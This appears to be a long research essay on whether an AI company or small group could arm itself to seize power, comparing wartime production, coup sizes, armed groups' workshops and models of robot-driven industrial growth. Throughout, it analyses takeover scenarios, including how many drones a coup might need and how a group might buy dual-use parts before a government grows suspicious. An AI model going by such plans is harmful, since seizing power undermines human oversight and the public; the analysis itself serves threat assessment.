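AI companies have no priority ratings, so they buy their place in the queue, most simply with a deposit. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers of gas turbines, sells reservations for production slots, which customers pay for before they place a full order. A buyer that cancels can lose the deposit, so the manufacturer has some assurance that the demand is real.

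Long contracts let a supplier expand by moving the risk of falling demand to the buyer, as the wartime leases and guarantees did. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to $6 billion of fibre-optic cable from Corning by 2030, and Corning planned to enlarge its factories in North Carolina. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner a reason to pay for restarting it.

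Purchase guarantees have also returned, in a form similar to the Defense Plant Corporation's machine tool orders. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, could not sell to other customers before April 2032. The guarantee had an initial value of $6.3 billion, but Nvidia pays nothing under it if CoreWeave finds enough customers.

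Nvidia also books its suppliers' capacity well in advance. In October 2025 it had about $50 billion of outstanding commitments for components and manufacturing. A smaller chip designer with an equally good product may wait longer because the factory has already promised its lines to Nvidia.

Unlike any of these contracts, a priority rating could move a new order to the front of the queue whether or not the customers ahead agreed. Suppose a turbine maker produces 20 gigawatts a year and has already sold the next 80. Without a rating, a new customer has to wait four years unless somebody ahead is willing to sell a slot.

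### Shortages in 2025 and 2026

The turbine example is close to the real situation. GE Vernova expected to finish 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of turbines under contract or reserved, and planned to reach an annual output of 20 gigawatts in mid-2026. In December 2025 Crusoe, a data centre developer, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, a start-up that was developing an airliner. The money created another supplier, but Boom did not expect to deliver the first turbines until 2027.

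Many developers wanted their own turbines because they could not get a grid connection. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that very large new sites might wait up to seven years for one. Bloomberg reported that two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty in late 2025 because the city's utility could not yet supply them with power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said around the same time that the company had chips it could not plug in. A grid connection is especially hard to speed up with money, because the utility needs permits, land for power lines and regulators' approval, and usually cannot auction places in the queue.

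Memory chips ran short for a different reason. New memory plants take years to build, so AI companies could only get more chips in the meantime by outbidding phone and computer makers. SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its memory production for 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by more than half.

High prices had some of the effect of a limitation order. In December 2025 Micron, another large memory maker, announced that it would stop selling to consumers under its Crucial brand and concentrate on larger customers, because of demand from data centres. No official ordered the diversion, but the buyers paid heavily for it, unlike a wartime government.

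### Wartime factories in 2026 dollars

American consumer prices have risen about twentyfold since 1942. The price index averaged 16.3 that year and was around 330 in 2026, so the roughly $25 billion that the United States spent on industrial facilities during the war becomes

$25 billion × 330 / 16.3 ≈ $506 billion.

The table applies the same method to two other wartime figures, using the index for 1943 for that year's munitions.

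| Spending | Original amount | 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| US industrial facilities, whole war | $25 billion | about $500 billion |
| US aircraft plants, 1940–1945 | $3.84 billion | about $78 billion |
| US munitions output, 1943 | $56.4 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Four technology companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | – | about $650 billion |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | – | about $81 billion |
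| Ukrainian drone contracts, first half of 2026 | 333.6 billion hryvnias | $7–8 billion |

Four companies thus planned to invest more in one year than the United States spent on war factories in the entire war. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised about as much when it went public as the United States had invested in aircraft plants. That was also about ten times the value of Ukraine's drone contracts for half a year. The Associated Press reports the amount raised in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

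The economy is much larger now than it was during the war, so these comparisons exaggerate the companies' ability to redirect it. The $25 billion was about 15 percent of American output in 1942, a share that would be nearly $5 trillion in 2026. Wartime plant investment, spread over five years, averaged about 3 percent of output a year. The four companies' spending in 2026 is about 2 percent of output, and some of it is abroad.

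A company that could afford all the wartime aircraft plants still could not pay for a war economy's output, which in 1943 alone cost more than a trillion of today's dollars. It could afford a drone programme on Ukraine's scale, but its leaders might not be able to spend the money that way. Shareholders, lenders and auditors expect it to go into AI, and several billion dollars of drones would be hard to pass off as an ordinary business expense.

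### Willing sellers and a permissive state

Surges in goods like these do not seem to depend on command powers. Ukraine expanded FPV drone output about as fast as the United States had expanded fighter output, and it used command powers mainly to keep workers and finished drones in the country. Private companies expanded computing power nearly as fast, though the number of chips grew more slowly, and they had no power to compel their suppliers.

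Both surges had advantages that a group arming itself against its government would lack. Corning, Nvidia and the Chinese motor factories wanted the business and could sell openly to buyers who were likely to return the next year. A group known to be planning an uprising would struggle to sign a 20-year power contract. A group that hid its purpose could buy motors and cameras, which have many ordinary uses, but turbines and grid connections are hard to get through resellers, and such large purchases attract attention.

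The state also helped in both cases. Ukraine removed taxes and bought the drones. The American government was trying to speed up permits for data centres, and a tax law of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year, which was more generous than the five-year write-offs of 1940. An AI company can therefore expand its legal business very quickly without command powers, as Davidson's open scenario requires. Once it began making weapons for itself, its suppliers would be far less certain to cooperate and the state far less certain to allow it.

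## How many weapons a seizure of power would need, and what armed groups have made

How much a group would rely on its suppliers depends partly on how many weapons it has to make. At four million FPV drones a year, Ukraine's manufacturers need about 22 hours to make the 10,000 that Davidson thinks might be enough to seize power. A group that needed only that many would not need a production surge.

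### Ten thousand drones or ten million

Davidson gave the figure, without a supporting calculation, when 80,000 Hours asked for the smallest force of robots that could stage a coup. As in his secret scenario, the drones would only have to take key targets and deter resistance, which past coups have sometimes done with a few battalions. He also assumed that the AI would be very good at political strategy and could build alliances and make the force look stronger than it was.

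Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, had pictured millions or tens of millions of drones. Davidson mentioned a million, but for following people around after a coup to make sure they did their work. The table compares these numbers with Ukrainian output, using the average price of about $1,800 per drone that Ukraine paid in 2024.

| Task | Drones | Time at 4 million a year | Cost at $1,800 each |
|---|---|---|---|
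| Seize key targets and intimidate key people (Davidson) | 10,000 | 22 hours | $18 million |
| Make people work after a coup (Davidson) | 1 million | 3 months | $1.8 billion |
| Overpower the state before it reacts (Wiblin) | 10 million | 30 months | $18 billion |

Drones that could carry out a coup without pilots would probably cost more than Ukrainian ones. But even at ten times the price, 10,000 of them would cost $180 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

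Only part of a force of 10,000 drones could fly at once, because small battery-powered drones usually fly for less than an hour. If each one flew for 30 minutes and then spent 90 minutes returning and recharging, 2,500 would be in the air at any time. That might be enough to watch the centre of a capital, but not a large country.

If the army fought back, 10,000 drones would not last long. Ukraine's forces received about 8,200 FPV drones a day in 2025, so 10,000 would equal little more than one day's deliveries. Ukraine did not defeat the Russian army even with 3 million in a year. The low figure of 10,000 is therefore plausible only if most of the armed forces never fight.

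### The size of past coups

Most armies have stayed out of the fighting in successful coups. Baynham notes in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* that scholars once underestimated the political threat from African armies because the armies were small, although coups there usually involved only a few hundred troops. The table combines Baynham's examples with two that Forethought cites.

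| Coup | Plotters' force | Size of the army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1960 | 200 | – | Mobutu, the army's chief of staff, took the capital |
| Gabon, 1964 | 150 | 600 | French troops restored the president within two days |
| Ghana, 1966 | 500 | 10,000 | The new rulers stayed until 1969 |
| Dahomey (now Benin), 1967 | 60 | about 800 in 1963 | The president lost power |
| Ghana, 1981 | 10 | – | The coup's leader ruled until 2001 |

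The coup in Gabon is a poor example of success, although Forethought lists it as one. The plotters arrested President Léon M'ba without firing a shot, and the public hardly reacted. But they had apparently not considered that France might intervene, and French paratroopers soon put M'ba back in office.

It is unclear how to apply these numbers to a large country. If the force has to grow in proportion to the army, the 5 percent of soldiers who acted in Ghana in 1966 would correspond to about 65,000 of America's 1.3 million active-duty troops. If it has to grow only with the number of important buildings and people, it could be much smaller. Baynham attributes the African coups partly to the weakness of new civilian institutions compared with the armies. The United States has courts and a Congress that most soldiers regard as legitimate, and state governors with their own National Guard units.

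Almost all the plotters in the table belonged to the army they were trying to win over. In Dahomey, for example, the president, General Christophe Soglo, had tried to use soldiers to break strikes, and an officer who disliked this turned his own units against Soglo. Sixty paratroopers were enough to remove him because the rest of the army had little wish to save him.

The statistics have the same limitation. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54 percent. But people mostly attempt a coup when they think it will work, so the rate among everyone who might like to try one would be much lower. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled another widely used list, count only coups by elites within the state apparatus. A company that builds its own army would not meet this definition, so their list cannot show how often such a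 company would win.

Insiders may need no visible force. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, writes that plotters who have coordinated extensively beforehand can simply announce that they have taken power. Such a coup needs few weapons because the plotters already have the support of people who control many more.

Mercenaries are a closer precedent for a private group. A small force of them could overthrow the government of a very weak state, but could not stay in control once a stronger state intervened. In May 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a small island state in the Indian Ocean, with about 50 men and overthrew its president. A former president had backed the operation and returned to office. In 1995 Denard tried again with around 30 men and captured the president, but France sent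 several hundred troops and Denard surrendered within days.

### Expectations and firepower

Davidson's explanation for small coups comes from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh argues that officers find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. They therefore try to join whichever side they expect the others to join, so plotters win if they can make their victory look inevitable.

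A simple example shows how this can make officers support a coup they dislike. Suppose a commander considers ending up on the losing side a cost of 10, and helping the plotters a cost of 1. If the coup has a probability q of succeeding, opposing it has an expected cost of 10q, while joining it costs 10(1 − q) + 1. Joining is better when

10(1 − q) + 1 < 10q, or q > 0.55.

The commander prefers the government but would join a coup that had a 60 percent chance of success. He might instead stay in his barracks, which is often all the plotters need. Davidson argued on AXRP that a tenth of the military could win this way even if most of the rest supported the government, because those supporters would not know how many of their colleagues felt the same.

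Private plotters would probably find it harder to win over the commander. He might serve under another general but see a chief executive with a drone army as an enemy of the country. If he counted helping the plotters as a loss of 8 instead of 1, he would join only if he thought their chance of success was above 90 percent. The group would then need a much more convincing display of force, or a political ally who made the takeover look lawful.

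Australian Outlook questions the theory for a similar reason, pointing out that Singh assumes both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their interests and political beliefs. Its review finds the case studies, mostly from Ghana, convincing but the statistics weaker. Singh showed that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, which he attributes to the officers' ability to shape expectations. These officers may succeed simply because they command more troops. If so, firepower matters more than Davidson's estimate allows.

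The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is evidence for Singh's view. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but his supporters persuaded the public and the army that the coup's leaders were weak, old and losing their troops. The plotters became almost certain that soldiers would disobey them, and they cancelled their attack on the parliament.

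The Soviet plotters' large arsenal did not guarantee victory, so building more drones might not help a group that nobody accepts as a government. But the plotters hesitated because they relied on human soldiers, who might disobey. Drones that obeyed every order would remove that doubt, and the group could make a credible threat with fewer of them.

Plotters may also face forces from outside the national army. In June 1966 paratroopers in Congo-Brazzaville took over part of the capital and cut its communications. More than 200 Cuban soldiers stationed there protected the government and its radio station, and the coup failed. The Cubans had no reason to follow the opinion of Congolese officers. A private group would need enough force to defeat any unit that refused to give in, and it could not know in advance how many would refuse.

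### Holding the country afterwards

Seizing a capital may take a day, but a new ruler also needs people to keep obeying. American counterinsurgency doctrine has often used the rule of thumb that controlling a hostile population takes 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For 340 million Americans, that would be 6.8 million. The rule is crude, and drones can't replace soldiers one for one, because soldiers can search houses and question witnesses. But it suggests that the force needed to occupy a resisting country is much closer to Wiblin's number than to Davidson's.

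The group would need far fewer drones if the population accepted the new government, because the existing police would keep working and the drones would only have to protect the group itself. The estimate of 10,000 therefore depends on how soldiers behave during the coup and how ordinary people and officials behave after it.

People can resist without weapons. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that had to give up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks advanced AI could weaken this check, because a ruler could replace people who refused to cooperate. But replacing them requires much more production than the coup itself. About 160 million people work in the United States. If 10 percent stayed home and each robot could do the work of two people, the ruler would need 8 million robots, most of them more complicated than a small drone. AI could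 do some office work without robots, which would reduce the number.

The group might be able to make these robots after the coup, whereas the argument from wartime production concerns what it can build beforehand. If officials and companies obeyed the new ruler, he could issue priority ratings and direct workers like any wartime government. If they did not, he would hold the presidential palace but not the state's command powers, and he would have to use the weapons he already had to force them to comply. The group would therefore need a large early arsenal if the public resisted.

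### Weapons made without a recognised state

Several armed groups have produced weapons without controlling an internationally recognised state. Each had thousands of supporters, so none was a small group in the sense used here. The table compares three of the best known.

| | Haganah, Palestine | Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | Resistance groups, Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1933–1948 | 2014–2017 | Since 2021 |
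| Reported output | 16,000 submachine guns, 150,000 grenades, 210 mortars and 3 million cartridges from October 1947 to July 1948 | Tens of thousands of rockets and mortar bombs | Homemade firearms for perhaps 26,000 fighters by 2022; no reliable total for drones |
| Workforce | About 45 at one cartridge factory; total uncertain | Uncertain | Many small volunteer teams |
| Main outside inputs | Polish machinery, imported metal | Materials bought in bulk, largely in Turkey | Chinese commercial drones and parts |
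| Territory | None formally, but it served an organised community | Governed millions of people | Several groups govern and tax large areas |

These quantities are large compared with 10,000 drones, although a grenade is a much simpler product than a drone that navigates by itself. The quantities are tiny compared with what a country at war produces.

### The Haganah's workshops

The Haganah was the main armed organisation of the Jewish community in Palestine under British rule. Its production figures in the table come from the historian Benny Morris. They include about two and a half months after Israel declared independence in May 1948, when the workshops already belonged to a state.

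The best-known plant, now a museum called the Ayalon Institute, made more than 2 million cartridges between 1945 and 1948. The Haganah bought its machines in Poland before the Second World War, but they reached Palestine only years later. Once the factory was set up, a handful of workers could run it, so labour was less of an obstacle than equipment.

The organisation lacked a state's legal powers, but it had much more support than an ordinary private group. The Jewish community in Palestine had about 630,000 members, elected institutions and its own system of contributions. In late 1947 its leaders began to call up young people for service. They could not imprison people who refused, as a government could, but social pressure was strong. Golda Meir also raised about $50 million from donors in the United States in early 1948.

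Imports soon exceeded what the workshops had made. By the end of May 1948, Czechoslovakia had supplied roughly 25,000 rifles, 5,000 machine guns and 50 million rounds of ammunition. The workshops had made less than a sixteenth as many rounds in the ten months covered by the table. Israel also had to buy its fighter planes abroad. Underground production helped keep a militia supplied, but the Haganah relied on a foreign state for weapons when it had to fight armies.

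The Haganah also did not have to defeat the incumbent state, because Britain had already decided to leave Palestine and completed most of its withdrawal in 1948. The Haganah's success is therefore weak evidence that a private force could arm itself and overthrow a government that intended to stay.

### Islamic State's standardised munitions

Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, made weapons on a larger scale. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, visited six of the group's production sites in Mosul in November 2016, while Iraqi forces were retaking the city. Its report that December described an industry in which a central authority issued exact specifications, separate workshops made different components, and inspectors checked quality and recorded stocks.

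Before it built this industry, the group took Mosul in June 2014 with a force that most estimates put between several hundred and about 1,500 fighters. The Iraqi garrison was many times larger, at least on paper, but officers left, units collapsed, and the attackers captured large quantities of US-supplied equipment. This fits Singh's account well, since the garrison might have held the city if its soldiers had expected one another to fight.

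Keeping Mosul was a very different task. The group ruled the city like a state, taxing residents and businesses, selling oil and taking over existing workshops. Researchers at King's College London estimated its income at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. The group's weapons industry therefore cannot show what a group could make without taxes or compulsion.

The group also used commercial drones, many of them to drop small bombs. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said that about 70 drones were in the air over Mosul during one 24-hour period and that they nearly stopped the Iraqi advance. A small number of drones could have a considerable local effect when the other side was unprepared. The group's tens of thousands of rockets and mortar bombs delayed its defeat, but Iraq and its allies, with a force of around 100,000 and American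 air support, still retook the city after nine months.

### Drones in Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and its opponents formed hundreds of new armed groups. Some fought alongside ethnic armies that had controlled territory for decades. In late 2022 the analyst Ye Myo Hein estimated that the new groups had about 65,000 fighters. Around 20 percent carried military-grade weapons, and another 40 percent, or 26,000 people, had homemade ones. The remaining 40 percent had neither, nearly two years after the coup, even though many of the groups operated where the army was weak.

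They made faster progress with drones. Small teams, often including students and technicians, adapted commercial models or assembled their own from imported parts. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began a major offensive near the Chinese border and used drones to attack military posts. They dropped about 25,000 bombs, by one estimate. The drones could be reused, so the alliance could have needed far fewer than 25,000 of them. If each dropped 50 bombs before it crashed, 500 would have been enough.

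The alliance captured many posts and several towns within months, including some where large garrisons surrendered. A BBC study in late 2024 found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country, though this included most of the big cities. In April 2024 the resistance also sent around 30 drones against military targets in the capital, Naypyidaw. The army said it had stopped them. The attack did not threaten the army's hold on the city, but it was too small to show whether 10,000 drones could have.

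Drones gave the resistance an advantage for perhaps a year. The army then bought large numbers of Chinese drones and jamming equipment and began to recover ground. China closed border crossings, which made parts and ammunition harder to get, and pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting. In April 2025 one of these armies handed back Lashio, the largest town captured in the offensive.

The ethnic armies tax trade and mining, and several conscript people in their areas. The newer groups have relied more on donations, and a shadow government has sold bonds to supporters abroad. The groups' drone workshops are the best of the three examples of production without a state's powers, because a team needs only a few people and parts that anyone can buy. But the groups worked in friendly territory, and most of their gains were in border regions far from the army's main bases.

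An AI company could replace many of these volunteers with robots, and it would have much more money. It would lack the territory and popular support that protected all three movements while they armed, though it could buy motors, cameras and machine tools openly for as long as the government took it for an ordinary business. It might finish 10,000 drones before the government became suspicious, but to make several million it would have to keep the government's trust for months or years.

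## Whether AI could take the place of each power

AI could replace some command powers much better than others. Some made up for a shortage of people or knowledge, which AI might supply. A company that staffed its weapons plants with robots, for example, would have little need to direct or conscript workers. It would still need metal, money and factories, and wartime governments used command powers to get all of these. Other powers forced somebody to give way, and greater intelligence would not give the company the authority to do that.

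### Three stages of automated labour

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could end the shortage of workers. They expect AI to master mental work before physical work. After that, robots could build factories that make more and better robots, and production could grow faster and faster. They call this an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

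In the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them in real time. AI could also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output might rise about tenfold, by multiplying three rough guesses: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run organisations, and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs. This may be too high, because the threefold figure comes from the gap between top firms and average ones, and top firms often have better workers and machines as well as better managers.

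AI could direct workers in place of trainers and supervisors, but it would not give a company any authority over those workers. A welder who takes instructions through an earpiece can still resign, strike or tell the police what the factory is making.

In the stage of fully autonomous robot factories, machines do the physical work too. Many kinds of machine, spread over many factories, would together make all the parts for more machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

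Their preferred method compares the value factories produce with the value of their equipment and buildings. American manufacturing in 2022 had about $5.40 of physical capital for every $2.60 of value it produced that year. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. They think better management by AI could shorten this to about a year or less.

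The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did the work of six people earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories and for savings on human engineers and managers, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. But they end their appendix by saying that initial doubling times would probably be a few years, so the one-year estimate is very uncertain.

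Nanotechnology, the last stage, is much more speculative. Tiny machines would copy themselves quickly, because small objects take less time to build, and then build larger things. Davidson and Hadshar compare them to fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), accepts that these animals prove fast doubling is physically possible, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. Hardly anyone has studied how difficult such technologies would be to develop. A group that had them could build up an arsenal starting from a laboratory, which would make the history of wartime factories largely irrelevant.

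### Binder's model of an automated economy

The number of robots can keep doubling only if the supply of steel, electricity and chips grows too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, models this for the whole American economy. Binder assumes that AI can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, using robots for physical work, but that no other technology improves.

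The model uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The American government asks businesses what they buy and from whom, then adds up the answers by industry. One entry might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. After the Second World War, military planners used this method to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

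At present, extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Suppose 100 machines can make 75 more in a year, after replacing any that wear out. If there are only enough workers for 100, the new ones stand idle. If the machines include robot workers, each year's output adds to the workforce, so growth compounds. All 175 can run the following year and make another 131, for a total of 306.

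In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series, Binder calculates the fastest growth that an economy could sustain if it reinvested everything:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the worn-out equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it needs to have. The equation divides all output among these uses and leaves nothing for people to consume. Binder solves it for g, the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. If g is 0.56 a year, output doubles in about 1.2 years.

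The table gives doubling times calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. In the last column, all plants run day and night except during maintenance, as in a wartime emergency.

| Assumption added | Years to double, current plant hours | Years to double, emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
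| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's main result, that output could double roughly every year, therefore applies to an economy that reinvests almost everything. It also depends more on the cost of robots than his article suggests. He writes there that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in the technical series the same increase lengthens the doubling time at current plant hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

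Other assumptions make the estimate too cautious. Binder notes later in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that manufacturers chose today's methods when labour was expensive and people had to be present. A robot economy could use methods better suited to robots.

### The slow start

Binder expects total output to take several years to double, because today's economy makes too few of the goods that rapid growth requires and industry would have to shift toward making them. Machinery is 1.1 percent of American output but would be 17.1 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

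American munitions output grew much faster than this, about 20-fold between 1940 and 1943. Output started from a very low level, and the country could divert metal, machines and people from other uses. Automation would increase the economy's total capacity, whereas command powers mainly changed who used it. A group that could not wait several years for that increase would also need to divert existing capacity, even if it had excellent robots.

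Binder's model also describes a whole economy in which every industry grows at the same rate, and a single company would own only part of such an economy. If a company's robot factory doubled every year but its steel supplier did not, the company would have to take steel from other customers or build its own mill, which would need ore and electricity.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Other models give far lower growth. Simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth between 2025 and 2045. An economy that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year would then double in about 12 years.

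### The robots available now

The first robots would have to come from today's factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Output has risen sharply since, but nobody has a reliable count. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three estimates for the first half of 2026, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a fourth.

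| Source of the estimate | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| China's national humanoid robotics industry group | over 40,000 | China, 97 percent of its world total |

The highest figure is about twice the lowest, but even the lowest exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole of 2025.

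Denain and Rivière also looked for the parts that would run out first if demand jumped. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The tightest limit comes from high-precision reducers, gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs about six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so either type would limit output to 500,000 robots a year, even if robot makers got all of them.

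This limit can rise, because making reducers does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chipmaking does. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a large jump in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their estimates exclude any help from robots in building robots, which might eventually bring output closer to Binder's tens of millions.

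Getting the robots to do useful work may be harder than building them. In *Physical AI*, a February report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2026) observed that humanoids could complete half marathons but struggled to find their way down a street. They seldom outperformed people in warehouses, and robots in general still worked best when engineers had designed them for one task. There has been some progress in factories, where robots from the Chinese company UBTECH have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines.

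Tesla has gone further with production. In May 2026 it stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, and converted their line to make its Optimus humanoid robots. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week by August. Tesla used most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories did specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas.

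In October, Elon Musk said that Tesla would deliver its Optimus robot to other companies around the end of 2027. He said that the AI still needed work, that the hands were the main hardware problem, and that Tesla had to make sure the robots did not wear out after a month of use. Lambert (2026) also reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks, because it does not have a large fleet of robots already collecting data, as it does with its cars.

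### Hands, repairs and the last human jobs

Forecasts differ on how long these problems will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems and their machines could maintain and expand themselves without any human help. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

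Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies do. Binder agrees and points to people who farm and weld with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples are good evidence that simple grippers can do a lot under skilled control. Tesla's experience suggests both sides are partly right, since its engineers are struggling with both the hands and the AI.

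Lee's other main concern is repair. A robot that must go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out is not worth buying. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour does $720 of work a day, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If it wore out after 30 days, it would have done $21,600 of work, and its owner would lose $8,400.

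A group that wanted weapons more than profit could accept that loss. Lee says that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use ones that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. His estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million affordable robots is therefore less relevant to a group that needs a few thousand.

Even very good robots might leave some jobs to people. Binder argues that this would not limit growth much. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Lee points out that the remaining tasks would be scattered. A mine in Chile might need a person on site for the 1 percent of the work that its machines could not do, and a worker in Texas could not fill that job.

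The remaining workers would also have more power over their employer. If 50 technicians kept 1,000 robots running, they could stop the plant by striking, and any one of them could report what the plant was making. Robots would thus remove most of a group's need to command labour, but the group would still need a few people to cooperate until robots could do every job in the plant.

### Materials: knowing what is needed and making others give way

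Wartime officials had to find out who needed which metal and when, and they needed the authority to make other users go without.

AI could greatly reduce the information problem. The Production Requirements Plan failed in 1942 partly because too few officials had to decide separately about thousands of plants. An AI system could total the parts lists of every product, estimate when each factory would need its metal, and revise the schedule whenever a delivery was late. It might have detected, for example, that some shipyards were holding steel they did not yet need.

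But some of the information was unreliable, because agencies and firms had reasons to ask for more metal than they needed. Better calculation can't correct a false figure without something to check it against. Wartime officials had the legal power to inspect a firm's books and premises, whereas a private buyer sees only its own stocks and what its suppliers choose to share. Solving the information problem across a whole economy therefore takes some authority too.

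AI would not solve the problem of authority, because a mill has no duty to break its contracts with other customers even if an AI correctly calculates that a drone company could make better use of the metal.

Binder expects prices to allocate much of the material and labor. Investors in robots and automated factories would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would start up. A rich group could get materials this way without a priority rating, but it would have to bid against all the other companies trying to build robots, which a wartime contractor with a high rating did not have to do.

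A group could offer higher prices in place of the state's power to put its orders first, but how well this worked would depend on the quantity it needed. It would need 120,000 planetary and 80,000 cycloidal reducers to staff its factories with 20,000 humanoids. That is 4 percent of a year's world output of each, and the group could probably buy them by paying more. Five million humanoids a year would require ten times the world's output of reducers, which the group could not buy at any price until manufacturers had built new plants. A government could not get that many either, though it could reserve all the existing reducers for itself.

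AI engineers might help most by redesigning products to avoid materials in short supply. Binder's technical series gives the example of replacing copper with aluminium. An aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, so most electrical equipment could use it. Other substitutions sacrifice more performance. High-temperature magnets for motors contain dysprosium, a rare metal that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar, and the ferrite magnets that could replace them store only about a tenth as much energy.

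Binder also argues that the world has enough minerals for a much larger economy, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. This is reassuring about the long run, but wartime officials had to divide what the mills could deliver in the next quarter, which more ore in the ground would not have increased.

Offering a higher price works least well when a government controls the supplier. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes China's dominance to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and heavy state backing. China already requires export licences for many drone parts and could do the same for robot gears. A Western company might then need a Chinese official's approval no matter how much it offered.

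### Finance: money and the risk of an unwanted factory

AI companies already raise and spend enough to pay for factories on a large scale. But during the war, the American government also took the risk that nobody would want a plant once the fighting ended. AI revenue could cover the loss on an unwanted plant only if the companies' owners were willing to spend it that way.

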